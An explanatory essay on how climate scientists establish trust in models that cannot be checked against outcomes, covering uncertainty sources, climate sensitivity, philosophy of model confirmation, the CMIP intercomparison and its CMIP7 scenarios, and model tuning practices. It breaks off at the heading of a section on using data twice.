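# Establishing trust in scientific models without ground truth: model intercomparison, ensembles and expert assessment

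## Why some models cannot be checked against the outcome

Scientists use models to work out how a system will behave when they cannot, or cannot yet, observe it. A model is a simplified description of the system, usually a set of equations that a computer solves. Scientists can check many models quickly. An engineer who forecasts tomorrow's output from a group of wind turbines knows a day later how good the forecast was, and after a year she has several hundred comparisons. Other models inform decisions that people must make long before they can compare the model with the outcome, such as how far to cut emissions, which crops to breed for a warmer century, how high to build a dike, and where to bury nuclear waste. The people who build these models have had to find other ways to decide how far to trust them. Climate science, whose results governments use directly, is probably the best documented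 case.

### What a climate model is

A climate model is a computer program that solves equations for the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. Modellers call it an Earth system model when it also simulates the carbon cycle. The program divides the air and the sea into a three-dimensional grid of cells. In global models, the cells are typically about a hundred kilometres wide and the grid has several dozen layers. Each cell holds a few numbers, such as temperature, humidity and wind. Equations for the conservation of momentum, mass, energy and water determine what flows between neighbouring cells over a short time step, and the program repeats the calculation until it has simulated a century or more.

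Many important processes are smaller than a grid cell. A single cumulus cloud may be a kilometre across, too small for the grid to represent. Modellers replace such processes with parameterisations, simplified formulas that estimate the average effect of a small process from quantities the grid does represent. For example, a formula can estimate the cloud cover in a cell from the cell's humidity. These formulas contain constants that measurements constrain only loosely.

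Modellers can test climate models against the past. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) describes an exercise, begun in 1990, in which groups simulated the years 1979 to 1988 using the sea surface temperatures and sea ice recorded at the time. The groups could then compare the simulated atmosphere with the real one. But modellers mainly use climate models to project the climate decades ahead if emissions follow a certain path, under carbon dioxide concentrations that have not occurred since thermometer records began. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker also notes in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that modellers make projections for several emission scenarios, at most one of which will come about. Because there is only one Earth, even the scenario closest to events will yield a single outcome rather than a series of trials.

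### Four sources of uncertainty

*The potential to narrow uncertainty in regional climate predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) separates three sources of uncertainty in a projection: the scenario, internal variability and the model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) distinguishes two sources of model uncertainty, poorly constrained parameter values and structural choices, such as the resolution and the physical assumptions behind a parameterisation. Researchers explore each of the resulting four sources in a different way.

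Nobody knows future emissions, which depend partly on decisions that the projections are meant to inform, so modellers run several scenarios. Internal variability is the climate's own fluctuation, such as the alternation of El Niño and La Niña years, which would occur without any change in emissions. Modellers measure it by running one model under one scenario many times from slightly different starting states. Climate Lab Book, a blog by climate scientists, describes it as an irreducible limit on the precision of regional predictions for the next couple of decades. To explore parameter uncertainty, a group can change the model's constants and run it again. Structural uncertainty is harder to assess because it concerns the form of the equations, including processes that nobody has put in. The usual approach is to compare models from different groups. A set of runs of the same experiment by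 different models is a multi-model ensemble, and Tebaldi and Knutti note in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* that it samples starting states, parameters and structure together. However, if every model lacks the same process, the spread between them does not reveal the omission.

Hawkins and Sutton find that model uncertainty and internal variability dominate regional climate projections for the next decade or two, while model and scenario uncertainty dominate many decades out. This makes it harder to test the models by waiting for observations, because chance fluctuations obscure the comparison most in the earliest years.

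### Forcing, feedback and climate sensitivity

A short formula shows how much hangs on the uncertain parts of a model. A forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance imposed from outside, such as added carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Climate scientists approximate the response by

N = F + λT

where F is the forcing, T the rise in global temperature, and N the resulting imbalance, the energy that enters the top of the atmosphere minus the energy that leaves it. The feedback parameter λ is the change in that balance for each degree of warming. (IPCC reports write α for λ.) In a stable climate λ is negative, since a warmer planet radiates more energy to space. Water vapour, which traps heat and increases with warming, makes λ less negative.

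Suppose carbon dioxide suddenly doubles and stays at that level. At first T is zero and the imbalance N equals the whole forcing F. As the planet warms, the imbalance shrinks, and warming stops when N reaches zero, at T = −F/λ. That final temperature rise is called the equilibrium climate sensitivity, or climate sensitivity for short. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment report (AR6), puts the forcing for a doubling at 3.93 W/m². With λ = −1.3 W/m² per degree, the sensitivity is 3.93/1.3, or about 3.0 °C. Changing λ by 0.5 to −0.8 raises the sensitivity to about 4.9 °C, while changing it by 0.5 the other way, to −1.8, lowers the sensitivity only to about 2.2 °C. Because λ is in the denominator, underestimating the damping changes the sensitivity much more than overestimating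 it by the same amount.

A shift of 0.5 is well within the scientific uncertainty. Forster and colleagues name clouds, which models have to parameterise, as the largest contribution to the uncertainty in λ. They assess the contribution of clouds alone to λ at +0.42 W/m² per degree, with a very likely range from −0.10 to +0.94. The chapter uses studies of individual processes to estimate a λ between −1.81 and −0.51, which by simple division would allow warming of 2.2 to 7.7 °C. Evidence from past climates and from the warming since the nineteenth century narrows this to a best estimate of 3 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, with only medium confidence in the upper end.

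Nobody will observe equilibrium climate sensitivity, because it describes a steady state centuries or more after a doubling of carbon dioxide with nothing else changed, and it leaves out the slow response of the ice sheets. Modellers rarely run their models that long. More often they raise carbon dioxide abruptly, plot the planet's energy imbalance against its warming for about 150 years, and extend the line to the point where the imbalance is zero. The line may bend as the pattern of warming changes, which is why Forster and colleagues conclude that the warming observed so far sets a firm lower bound on sensitivity but cannot, alone, set an upper one.

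### Confirmation by degrees

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can show such a model to be correct. At the time, US agencies wanted "validated" models of groundwater and radioactive waste, especially for the repository planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

Verifying a model, in the strict sense, means demonstrating that it is true. This is possible only in a closed system, where every component is independently established, as in a mathematical proof. Models of nature are open because their inputs are incomplete, averages over a grid cell discard what happens inside it, and the measurements themselves rest on assumptions. When a prediction fails, the modeller learns that something is wrong, but often not which part. A successful prediction is even harder to interpret, because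 different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel. Concluding that a model is right because its predictions match the data is therefore a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent.

For example, the energy balance formula can be fitted to a present imbalance of 0.8 W/m² and a warming so far of 1.3 °C, both close to values in the AR6 chapter. The same chapter gives a very likely range of about 2.0 to 3.5 W/m² for total human forcing since 1750. The range is wide mostly because the cooling effect of aerosols (fine particles that reflect sunlight and alter clouds) is uncertain. At the low end, λ must be about −0.9 to match the record, which means a sensitivity of 4.3 °C. At the high end, λ must be about −2.1, which means a sensitivity of 1.9 °C. Both combinations reproduce the past, but their projections diverge as carbon dioxide comes to outweigh aerosols.

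Oreskes and colleagues also had some evidence from practice. Hydrologists had taken groundwater models that matched historical data well and compared their forecasts with later events. In one review of five such cases, no model had predicted the future accurately, and in several, modellers had calibrated on records too short to cover the range of natural conditions. We can infer little from five groundwater models about how often climate models go wrong, but these cases show that a model can fit past data well and still forecast poorly.

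A model can still be confirmed to some degree. The more numerous and varied its successful tests, the more probable it is that the model has no serious flaw. Oreskes and colleagues wanted modellers to stop using the words "verified" and "validated" and to describe how well a model performs against data and against other models. They saw models as mainly heuristic, useful for exploring what-if questions and showing where data are missing.

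The logical half of this argument covers every empirical claim, as the three concede when they write that no general proposition about the natural world can be certain. So logic alone gives no reason to trust a climate model less than a weather model, which is equally unverifiable in their sense. People rely on weather models because forecasters have scored them against the next day's weather many thousands of times. Climate projections have no comparable supply of confirming cases close to their intended use, and this lack justifies caution more than the logical point does.

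### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks that "confirming the model" is the wrong aim, even by degrees. Modellers usually know from the outset that a model is false as a complete account of its target, since they simplified it on purpose. And if users take a good fit as support for the model in general, they may trust results that the fit does not support. She proposes testing the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

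She defines this in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a context if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose, where the context includes the users, their method and the circumstances. Her example is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center run to predict whether the sea will pass dangerous levels within 48 hours. The model may be adequate for them in a climate like today's, but that doesn't establish whether it would be adequate in a different climate.

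When a model is used repeatedly, evaluators can test its adequacy directly on a sample of those uses. For climate projections, they have to infer adequacy from how the model is built, how well its components perform and how well it does on other tasks. The less a test resembles the intended use, the weaker the support it gives. Parker's real-world example is a study of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, in which researchers built a model to screen water policies up to 2100. They checked whether it put past lake levels on the correct side of damage thresholds, and whether experts and local stakeholders found its response to changes in the dikes plausible. They then declared it fit for purpose without explaining why these checks together were enough. Parker notes that evaluators often leave this step implicit, and she does not give a rule for it either.

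The philosopher Joel Katzav has objected that the standard of adequacy for purpose is too demanding for climate models, because it is often unclear whether they can predict long-term change to within a stated margin. He would ask only whether their results are "real possibilities", roughly, outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out. Parker replies that identifying real possibilities is itself a purpose, and that adequacy for it is easier to show. The reply works as a defence of her framework, but a planner who wanted the odds of 4 °C of warming would get only a list of outcomes that could happen.

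Her view fits what climate scientists do. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, reports that they downweighted or excluded some recent models when estimating future warming but kept them for some other variables. That would make little sense if a model were simply valid or invalid. Her view does not remove the original difficulty, however. Parker acknowledges this in a 2024 handbook chapter, also titled *Model Evaluation*, which lists limited observations and the opacity of models among the obstacles to evaluation.

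### The same gap in proofs about AI systems

Attempts to prove that an AI system is safe run into this difficulty too. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. This requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and a proof that the system will cause no harm holds only relative to that description. They respond to the objection that the world is too complex to describe by saying that the guarantee can include the uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it for situations that a powerful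 AI system may itself bring about for the first time, and the evidence will be as indirect as it is for the climate of 2100. Dalrymple and colleagues fairly point out that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit, but explicit assumptions still need testing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes such verifiable models as ones that "remain challenging to construct".

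### What climate scientists do instead

Climate scientists can test their models only against the past but use them to project the future, and they have developed a series of practices for working within that limit. Modelling groups agree on a common experiment, so that differences in output come from the models. They tune uncertain parameters and, when they follow good practice, publish how they did it. They compare the results with observations and check old forecasts whose dates have passed. Analysts then combine models that are not independent because they share code and ideas, look for relationships across models that let a present-day measurement narrow a projection, and decide how to treat models that warm far more than other evidence supports. Expert panels assess the whole literature, state the remaining uncertainty in words and numbers, and answer critics. Researchers on crops,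 water and energy also run model intercomparisons. People who hope to certify world models for AI would need to know which of these steps carry over and who could do the reviewing.

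## Setting a common experiment: the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project

Climate modellers organise their common experiments as model intercomparison projects (MIPs), in which many groups run the same experiment with different models and publish the output in a common format. The organisers decide what every group must hold fixed, what each group may choose, how much work they can ask for and who may see the results. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is the main MIP for global climate models. Its organisers have revised these decisions several times since the mid-1990s, and CMIP is now in its seventh phase, CMIP7.

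### From AMIP to CMIP7

CMIP grew out of the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), an exercise begun in 1990 in which groups ran their atmosphere models with observed sea surface conditions. Every group also used the same values for sunlight and carbon dioxide and delivered output in a standard format. Because the models did not have to simulate the ocean, errors in the output pointed to the atmosphere model. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues report that 31 groups, nearly the whole field, had taken part by 1995.

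A model with imposed sea surface temperatures cannot project global warming, because it does not calculate how the sea warms. Few groups had coupled an atmosphere to an ocean by the early 1990s, and the IPCC's 1992 supplementary report compared four coupled models. CMIP1 (1996) collected coupled simulations of the present climate, and CMIP2 (1997) collected simulations in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. Storage was scarce, so groups submitted a few variables averaged over each month. In 1999 the organisers asked for many more variables, with daily values if possible. They received only 12 complete sets, too late for the IPCC's 2001 report.

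The IPCC had also commissioned 40 emissions scenarios for that report but approved them only a year before publication, so most groups managed to run only two. The organisers therefore included scenarios in CMIP3 and scheduled it so that its results would be ready for the next report. They also gave any researcher or student in the world access to all the data, more than 30 terabytes. Previously only a few modelling groups had had access.

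Open data brought more users and more requests. CMIP5 (the organisers skipped a number to match the IPCC's reports) included experiments for many fields outside climate modelling, and it took so much computing and staff time that it blocked other research at the centres. The planners of CMIP6 wanted it to be less closely tied to the IPCC. They took the scenarios out of the compulsory core, let research communities propose their own MIPs, and endorsed 22 of them. This did not relieve the centres much. In *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, the design paper for the current phase, Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) write that the requests together looked like one monolithic demand. The centres also still hurried to finish everything in time for AR6.

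CMIP7's organisers have accepted that the IPCC's timetable will affect the work, and have tried to limit its influence to a short list of experiments. They endorse individual experiments instead of whole MIPs. The experiments that assessments need most form an optional set called the Assessment Fast Track, and the MIPs otherwise work at their own pace.

### The compulsory core

Every participating centre must run a fixed set of experiments called the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate). Centres repeat the older DECK experiments from phase to phase, so modellers can compare a new model with its predecessors. The run lengths below are the minimum for CMIP7.

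| Run | What modellers impose | Simulated years | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere only | Observed sea temperatures and sea ice, 1979–2021 | 43 | Errors of the atmosphere model |
| Pre-industrial control | Constant conditions of 1850 | 400 | Drift and internal variability |
| Abrupt quadrupling | Four times the carbon dioxide of 1850, at once | 300 | Feedbacks and climate sensitivity |
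| Gradual increase | Carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year | 150 | Warming while the gas is still rising |
| Historical | Estimated human and natural drivers, 1850–2021 | 172 | Fit to the observed record |
| Three fixed-sea runs | The model's own 1850 sea, with the drivers of 1850, those of 2021, or four times the carbon dioxide | 30 each | The forcing that the model itself produces |

The control run is the baseline for the others. Before it starts, modellers run the model until the simulated ocean has more or less settled, which can take thousands of simulated years. If the ocean is still adjusting, some of the warming in a later experiment will be leftover drift. The organisers set no rule for this preparation, but they say that surface temperature should ideally drift by much less than 1 °C per century, the historical rate of warming. The control run includes the average volcanic haze of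 1850 to 2021, because a difference in volcanic or solar forcing between the control and the historical run can also cause drift.

The quadrupling run and the fixed-sea runs separate the terms of the energy balance formula, N = F + λT. When the sea is held fixed, T stays near zero, so the imbalance N is roughly the forcing F. Suppose a model shows an imbalance of 8 W/m² in the fixed-sea run with quadrupled carbon dioxide, and in the quadrupling run its imbalance has fallen to 4 W/m² once the planet has warmed by 3 °C. Then λ is (4 − 8)/3, or about −1.3 W/m² per degree, and warming would stop at 6 °C. Modellers usually halve this figure to get the sensitivity to a doubling, which here is 3 °C. In some models the response to a doubling differs a lot from the scaled-down response to a quadrupling, so the Fast Track also includes a doubling run. The organisers have also lengthened the quadrupling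 run from 150 to 300 years, because extrapolating from the shorter run gives a less reliable sensitivity.

In the gradual run, carbon dioxide doubles after about 70 years. The warming at that point is smaller than the equilibrium warming because the ocean is still taking up heat. It is also closer to the warming people experience while emissions continue.

The historical run became part of the DECK only in CMIP7. Comparing it with the atmosphere-only run helps locate errors. If a model simulates rainfall well when given observed sea surface temperatures but badly when it computes its own, the error probably comes from the ocean model or the coupling.

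### Common inputs and what they hide

All modelling centres use the same historical datasets, which cover greenhouse gases, aerosol emissions, fires, land use, volcanoes, ozone and the sun. The resulting forcing still differs between models. For example, two models can simulate different clouds from the same sulphur emissions, and therefore different amounts of cooling. This is why the runs with fixed sea-surface temperatures, used to estimate forcing, were optional in CMIP6 but are now compulsory.

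An error or gap in a shared dataset affects every model at once. For example, Dunne and colleagues report that the organisers could not validate a dataset of ice-sheet meltwater in time and so make no formal recommendation. Yet missing meltwater is one suspected reason why observed temperature trends in the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of, or outside, the range that CMIP6 models simulate.

Organisers also have to choose whether to prescribe carbon dioxide emissions or the resulting concentrations. In earlier phases, groups ran the scenarios with the same concentrations, which made the models easier to compare but left out the uncertainty about how much of the emitted gas land and ocean will absorb. In CMIP7 the organisers prefer that models which include the carbon cycle start from emissions and compute the concentrations themselves. This makes comparison harder because the concentrations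 then differ between models. When CMIP6 groups simulated the past this way, their models' concentrations for 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high. The organisers therefore ask groups that run the scenarios from emissions to repeat at least one with prescribed concentrations, so that analysts can see what the carbon cycle contributes.

### Specialist MIPs, the archive and model descriptions

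The specialist MIPs add experiments for particular questions. To find out what caused the warming so far, groups repeat the historical run with greenhouse gases alone, with aerosols alone, and with only the sun and volcanoes. They run each version at least three times to average out chance fluctuations. Another MIP tests models on the orbit and greenhouse gases of 127,000 years ago, when the Arctic was warmer. Others deal with clouds, the carbon cycle or deliberate cooling of the planet. CMIP now works with 40 MIPs, according to *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026).

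The output goes into a shared archive, the Earth System Grid Federation, spread across computer centres in several countries. CMIP has supported tools that convert each group's files into the standard format. Participants negotiate which variables to store, since every extra variable requires disk space and labour at every centre. For CMIP7, the organisers started from 132 widely used variables. Steering groups then combined requests from the MIPs and the public into one list, with 106 authors from 25 countries taking part.

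Users also need to know how a model is formulated, which in earlier phases they had to piece together from journal articles, websites and databases. Every centre in CMIP7 must now register a high-level description of its model by answering a common set of questions. The organisers are also adding software that automatically compares a model's output with observations when a centre publishes it.

### Choosing the scenarios

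A CMIP scenario is a path of emissions and land use, which teams compute with energy-economy models from assumptions about population, income, technology and policy. Climate models take so much computing time that groups can run only a few paths. ScenarioMIP, the MIP that selects them, began the current round with a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023. Its committee sent a draft to about 80 advisers and then opened a second draft to public review. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven resulting scenarios. Energy-economy teams produced versions of each, and the organisers picked one "marker" version per scenario for the climate models.

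In the High scenario, governments roll back their climate policies. Medium continues the policies of 2025 unchanged. Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative explore ways of meeting the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, and two more scenarios start on the High or the Medium path and cut emissions steeply later. Every scenario has to be plausible, meaning its likelihood is not negligible. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and attach no probabilities. The judgment also rests on the unrealistic assumption that climate change does not damage the economies in the scenarios, which they make so that impact researchers can work out the damage separately. This assumption weakens the plausibility of the High scenario most, because damage would be largest there.

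Since at least 2017, critics have questioned in journals whether the highest emissions scenarios are plausible. The highest scenario of CMIP5, RCP8.5 (published in 2011), and its CMIP6 successor, SSP5-8.5, describe a century dominated by coal. In SSP5-8.5, annual emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues now agree that emissions this high "have become implausible", and cite the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. In the new High scenario, annual emissions reach about 55 billion tonnes in 2100.

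In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather compared the old and new paths with an emulator, a fast, simple model fitted to reproduce global results. He found that High leads to 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, with a 5–95% range of 2.6 to 4.4 °C, while SSP5-8.5 leads to about 4.6 °C. He used the same emulator, fitted to the climate sensitivity assessed in AR6, for both paths, so the whole drop comes from lower emissions. The PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, where Van Vuuren works, puts High at about 3.5 °C in its *New Global Climate Scenarios*. The CMIP7 models may give other figures.

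The change became a political story. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, quotes a post in which the US president claimed that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were wrong. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, replied that each phase gets a new set of scenarios and that this one had been planned for years. The reply is right about the physics, since a scenario is an input to the models and retiring it does not show that they respond wrongly to it. It is less complete about how people used the old scenario. Hausfather estimates that real progress explains about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C between SSP5-8.5 and the warming expected under current policies, and that the rest exists because the old path was never a likely outcome. Many readers thought it was. Even Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues, who are careful critics of CMIP, refer to RCP8.5 in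 passing as the "business as usual" scenario. An instant quadrupling of carbon dioxide is far less plausible than RCP8.5, but it doesn't cause this confusion because nobody mistakes it for a forecast.

ScenarioMIP also made the debate harder to settle. Its design paper came out in April 2026, but Pielke, who writes the newsletter The Honest Broker, quotes terms that barred people from sharing the scenario data, or analyses based on them, on social media or in the press until 1 September. For almost five months, public commentators had to rely on the illustrative data published with the paper. The restriction conflicts with the project's reputation for open data, though there may be good reasons to give researchers a head start.

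Very large warming remains possible even though the highest scenario is now lower. CMIP says on its website that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 under the High scenario, because the climate may be more sensitive than the best estimate. Hausfather estimates a roughly 60% chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 under that scenario. At the low end of the range, Van Vuuren and colleagues consider some overshoot of 1.5 °C unavoidable, so every scenario now exceeds that level at some point.

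### Where CMIP7 stands

Dingley and colleagues, who help to run CMIP, expect more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data, more than 150 times the volume of CMIP3. They have asked centres to run the High and Very Low scenarios first, so that researchers studying regional climate, impacts and ice sheets can start with the two extremes.

The timetable has been less firm. In CMIP6, there were about five years between the first scenario data and the last climate runs, so several of the projected years had already passed when the results came out. Van Vuuren and colleagues planned to start the new scenario runs in spring 2026 and finish the first batch in about three months. In May, Dingley and colleagues expected the first data by the summer and wider publication by the end of the year. The first runs took place in the spring, but on 1 September Hausfather wrote that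 groups were just starting the full simulations and that he expected initial results later in 2026. The organisers' deadline is also unsettled, because by May governments had not agreed when the IPCC should publish its next reports.

### What the common experiment costs

The compulsory runs total about 1,150 simulated years per model. Running seven scenarios to 2150 adds roughly 880 more, and ScenarioMIP would like at least five runs of each scenario, which would raise those 880 years to about 4,400. These figures exclude specialist experiments and the staff's work of checking, converting and documenting the output. Dunne and colleagues concede that modelling centres bear most of the burden, while the people who analyse the data get the credit.

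Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues worry more about the protocol's effect on research. Every group wants to have its newest global model ready for each international phase. They argue that this draws effort away from simpler models, which often make a process easier to understand. Open data has also separated the people who use models from the people who build them. In a sample of 280 papers based on CMIP5, 98 tried to interpret the models' results, and none of these examined the parameterisations involved. The models had become black boxes, and their developers could learn little from such papers, although improving models had been one of AMIP's main aims.

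The sample supports the point about black boxes fairly well, though the three researchers sorted the papers by title and abstract and call their classification partly subjective. They leave open whether climate science would have advanced faster without CMIP, which is much harder to say. Dunne and colleagues credit the shared archive with improving understanding, for instance of what drives climate sensitivity in the models.

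Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues find that methods have become more alike under the common protocol, and the abrupt quadrupling is now a standard tool. They don't claim that the models' results have converged. They cite the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who think convergence unlikely because the parts of a climate model interact so strongly that modellers struggle to trace an error to one of them. If that is right, policymakers should not wait for the models to agree. Agreement would be hard to interpret anyway, because groups volunteer for CMIP, so the set of models is not a designed sample of the possibilities.

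Centres still take part because CMIP shares out the work of defining experiments, preparing input data and devising file formats, and makes their results easier to compare. Taking part also brings visibility. Four of the seven figures in the summary for policymakers of the IPCC's 2007 report drew on CMIP results, and a centre that stayed out would have been missing from them. Nobody provides permanent funding for the centres or for the teams that prepare the forcing data, so each takes part as far as its national budget allows. Some climate scientists want a permanent service to take over the routine runs for assessments and planners, but Dunne and colleagues answer that no centre or country yet has the models and infrastructure to provide one.

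## Tuning models and disclosing how it was done

The CMIP protocol fixes the experiments but lets each centre choose the values of its model's uncertain constants. Before the compulsory runs, modellers tune the model by adjusting these constants until it matches chosen targets. Their choices can change how much the model warms, but for a long time few outsiders could find out how a centre had made them. In *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017) note that CMIP5 did not require centres to describe their tuning. They suggest that many modellers regarded tuning as tinkering that did not merit publication, and that some may have feared that describing it would help people who dispute climate projections. In 2016 the journal Science called tuning a taboo subject, but RealClimate disputed this account.

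### Targets, parameters and the order of work

Nearly every centre first tunes its model's energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth receives about 340 W/m² of sunlight on average, and in a stable climate it reflects or radiates the same amount back to space. A shift of 1 W/m² in a coupled model's balance typically changes its global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C, so a model that starts slightly out of balance drifts into a climate that is too hot or too cold.

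Modellers then choose which parameters to adjust, usually those that are least certain and affect the target most. Many of these are in the cloud formulas. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 W/m² on balance, but scientists know this figure only to within several W/m², and changing it by 5% moves the energy balance by 1 W/m². For example, several models share a parameter that scales how fast ice crystals fall. Faster crystals leave less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. Modellers look for the value at which absorbed sunlight and heat loss match.

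A model can have the correct energy balance because two errors cancel out. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* describes a version of the German model ICON that had undergone many changes without retuning. It came close to balance only because it overestimated both the sunlight absorbed and the heat emitted. It also had too little cloud. The researchers retuned it by hand, varying 13 parameters and using about 300 simulations.

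Modellers tune a climate model in stages, from small parts to the whole. They first tune single parameterisations, often by running one column of the atmosphere model and comparing it with a much finer simulation of the same conditions. *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility* describes this for low clouds in two French climate models, where the fine simulations stand in for measurements that are hard to collect. Modellers then tune the atmosphere, ocean and land separately, prescribing the inputs that the other components would normally supply. Finally, they couple the components and correct the remaining errors.

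Modelers have to stop tuning at some point. CAP7 (2025), the project behind Germany's contribution to CMIP7, planned to freeze the code of its model ICON-XPP, apply the final tuning, and then start the long preparatory run in which the ocean settles. Changing a parameter after that could mean repeating the run. By October 2025, tuning had used most of the project's computing allocation for the year and produced hardly any data to store.

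### What the modelling centres reported

Hourdin and colleagues published a survey from 2014 in which 23 modelling centres explained how they tuned their models, with one response per centre. All but one reported adjusting parameters to obtain properties they wanted.

| Practice | Share of centres |
|---|---|
| Adjust the atmosphere and land with sea temperatures imposed | 83% |
| Adjust the coupled model under conditions of 1850 | 74% |
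| Treat the global energy balance as a decisive target | 70% |
| Frequently adjust the formulas for cloud droplets and ice | 65% |
| Treat global surface temperature as a decisive target | 26% |
| Use simulations of the twentieth century to adjust parameters | 21% |

The centres disagreed most about whether to consider twentieth-century warming when developing their models. For 35% it was a very important or decisive consideration, while 30% would not consider it at all. Some modellers want to keep the warming record aside as an independent test, and others think developers should use it because it is a valuable observation. The centres were attending a workshop on tuning, so they may have been more comfortable with tuning than the rest of the field.

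More centres gave weight to the warming record when tuning than adjusted parameters using simulations of the twentieth century. There are other ways to tune to the record. Short atmosphere runs let developers estimate a model's forcing and sensitivity, and a developer who sees a good match can stop changing an influential parameter. Hourdin and colleagues doubt that developers who say they did not tune to the record can be sure of it.

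### Several acceptable tunings of one model

*Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012), by Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues, was perhaps the first article devoted entirely to tuning, according to RealClimate. The group found considerable ambiguity in the choice of parameters for MPI-ESM, the model of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, and presented three plausible versions with different tunings. Tuning affected climate sensitivity less than they had anticipated, which was reassuring, but the result covers only one generation of one model.

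*Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model* describes two alternative versions of CM3, a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton. They reach the desired energy balance with different cloud parameters, all within the range that the laboratory's other models use. The original CM3 warmed too little over the twentieth century because aerosols made its clouds cool the planet strongly. The alternative with weaker cooling came closer to the observed warming, but did so by letting cloud droplets turn into rain at a smaller size than observations support.

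Critics have noticed the freedom that tuning gives modellers. *The art and science of climate model tuning* (2016), a post on the blog of the climate scientist Judith Curry, asks how every model can reproduce twentieth-century warming when their sensitivities differ by a factor of two. The premise is overstated, since CM3 warmed too little and the Hamburg model of the same generation too much, but the question is fair. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that the more sensitive models in one ensemble had a smaller total forcing, so the models' simulated warming differed less than their sensitivities would suggest. The pattern was less clear in CMIP5. Hourdin and colleagues think the pattern could mean that some groups had tuned their models to the warming record, intentionally or not.

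### A model tuned to match the warming record

The Hamburg institute later did this openly. After CMIP5, its modellers found and corrected programming errors in their atmosphere model. The corrected version, finished in October 2013, had a climate sensitivity of about 7 °C, twice that of its predecessor, because low clouds over the tropics dissolved quickly as the model warmed and let in more sunlight. The predecessor already warmed more than observed. The modellers did not want to undo the corrections, and they had no adjustable aerosol cooling to offset the extra warming. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) explains that the group therefore decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 °C. The group discussed rejecting any version above 4 °C, and would probably have rejected one below 2 °C.

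To do this they needed a quick way to measure sensitivity, because a coupled run would have taken weeks to months while the ocean settled. They ran the atmosphere model alone for ten years with observed sea temperatures, and for another ten with the sea 4 °C warmer everywhere. Both runs finished overnight. The change in the energy balance per degree of warming gave the feedback parameter λ, and they multiplied the old model's known sensitivity by the ratio of the old λ to the new one. The old model had a sensitivity of 3.5 °C, and the corrected version had about half its λ, which gives 7 °C.

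The most effective adjustment was to increase the rate at which shallow convective clouds mix with the surrounding air, which the group raised tenfold in an early test. Stronger mixing leaves more moisture in the layer above the lowest clouds, so the model loses less cloud as it warms. After other changes, the sensitivity rose back to 4.8 °C. Lowering it again conflicted with other goals because some of the adjustments thinned the Arctic sea ice or dried out tropical land. The final version has a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C, and its simulated warming closely follows the observed record.

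Mauritsen and Roeckner also used a simple two-layer model to estimate that, had they kept the climate sensitivity of 7 °C, their climate model would have warmed about 0.5 °C more than observed. Raising the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m² would have corrected the total but left the model too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, whereas greenhouse gas forcing rose more steadily. Matching the total warming is therefore a weaker test than matching how the warming developed over time.

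Mauritsen and Roeckner (2015) described the tuning in a conference abstract, *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model to match 20th Century warming*, five years before the full paper. The 2020 paper comes with the notes the group took during the experiments, including the settings and feedback of each one.

### Why the same data cannot count twice

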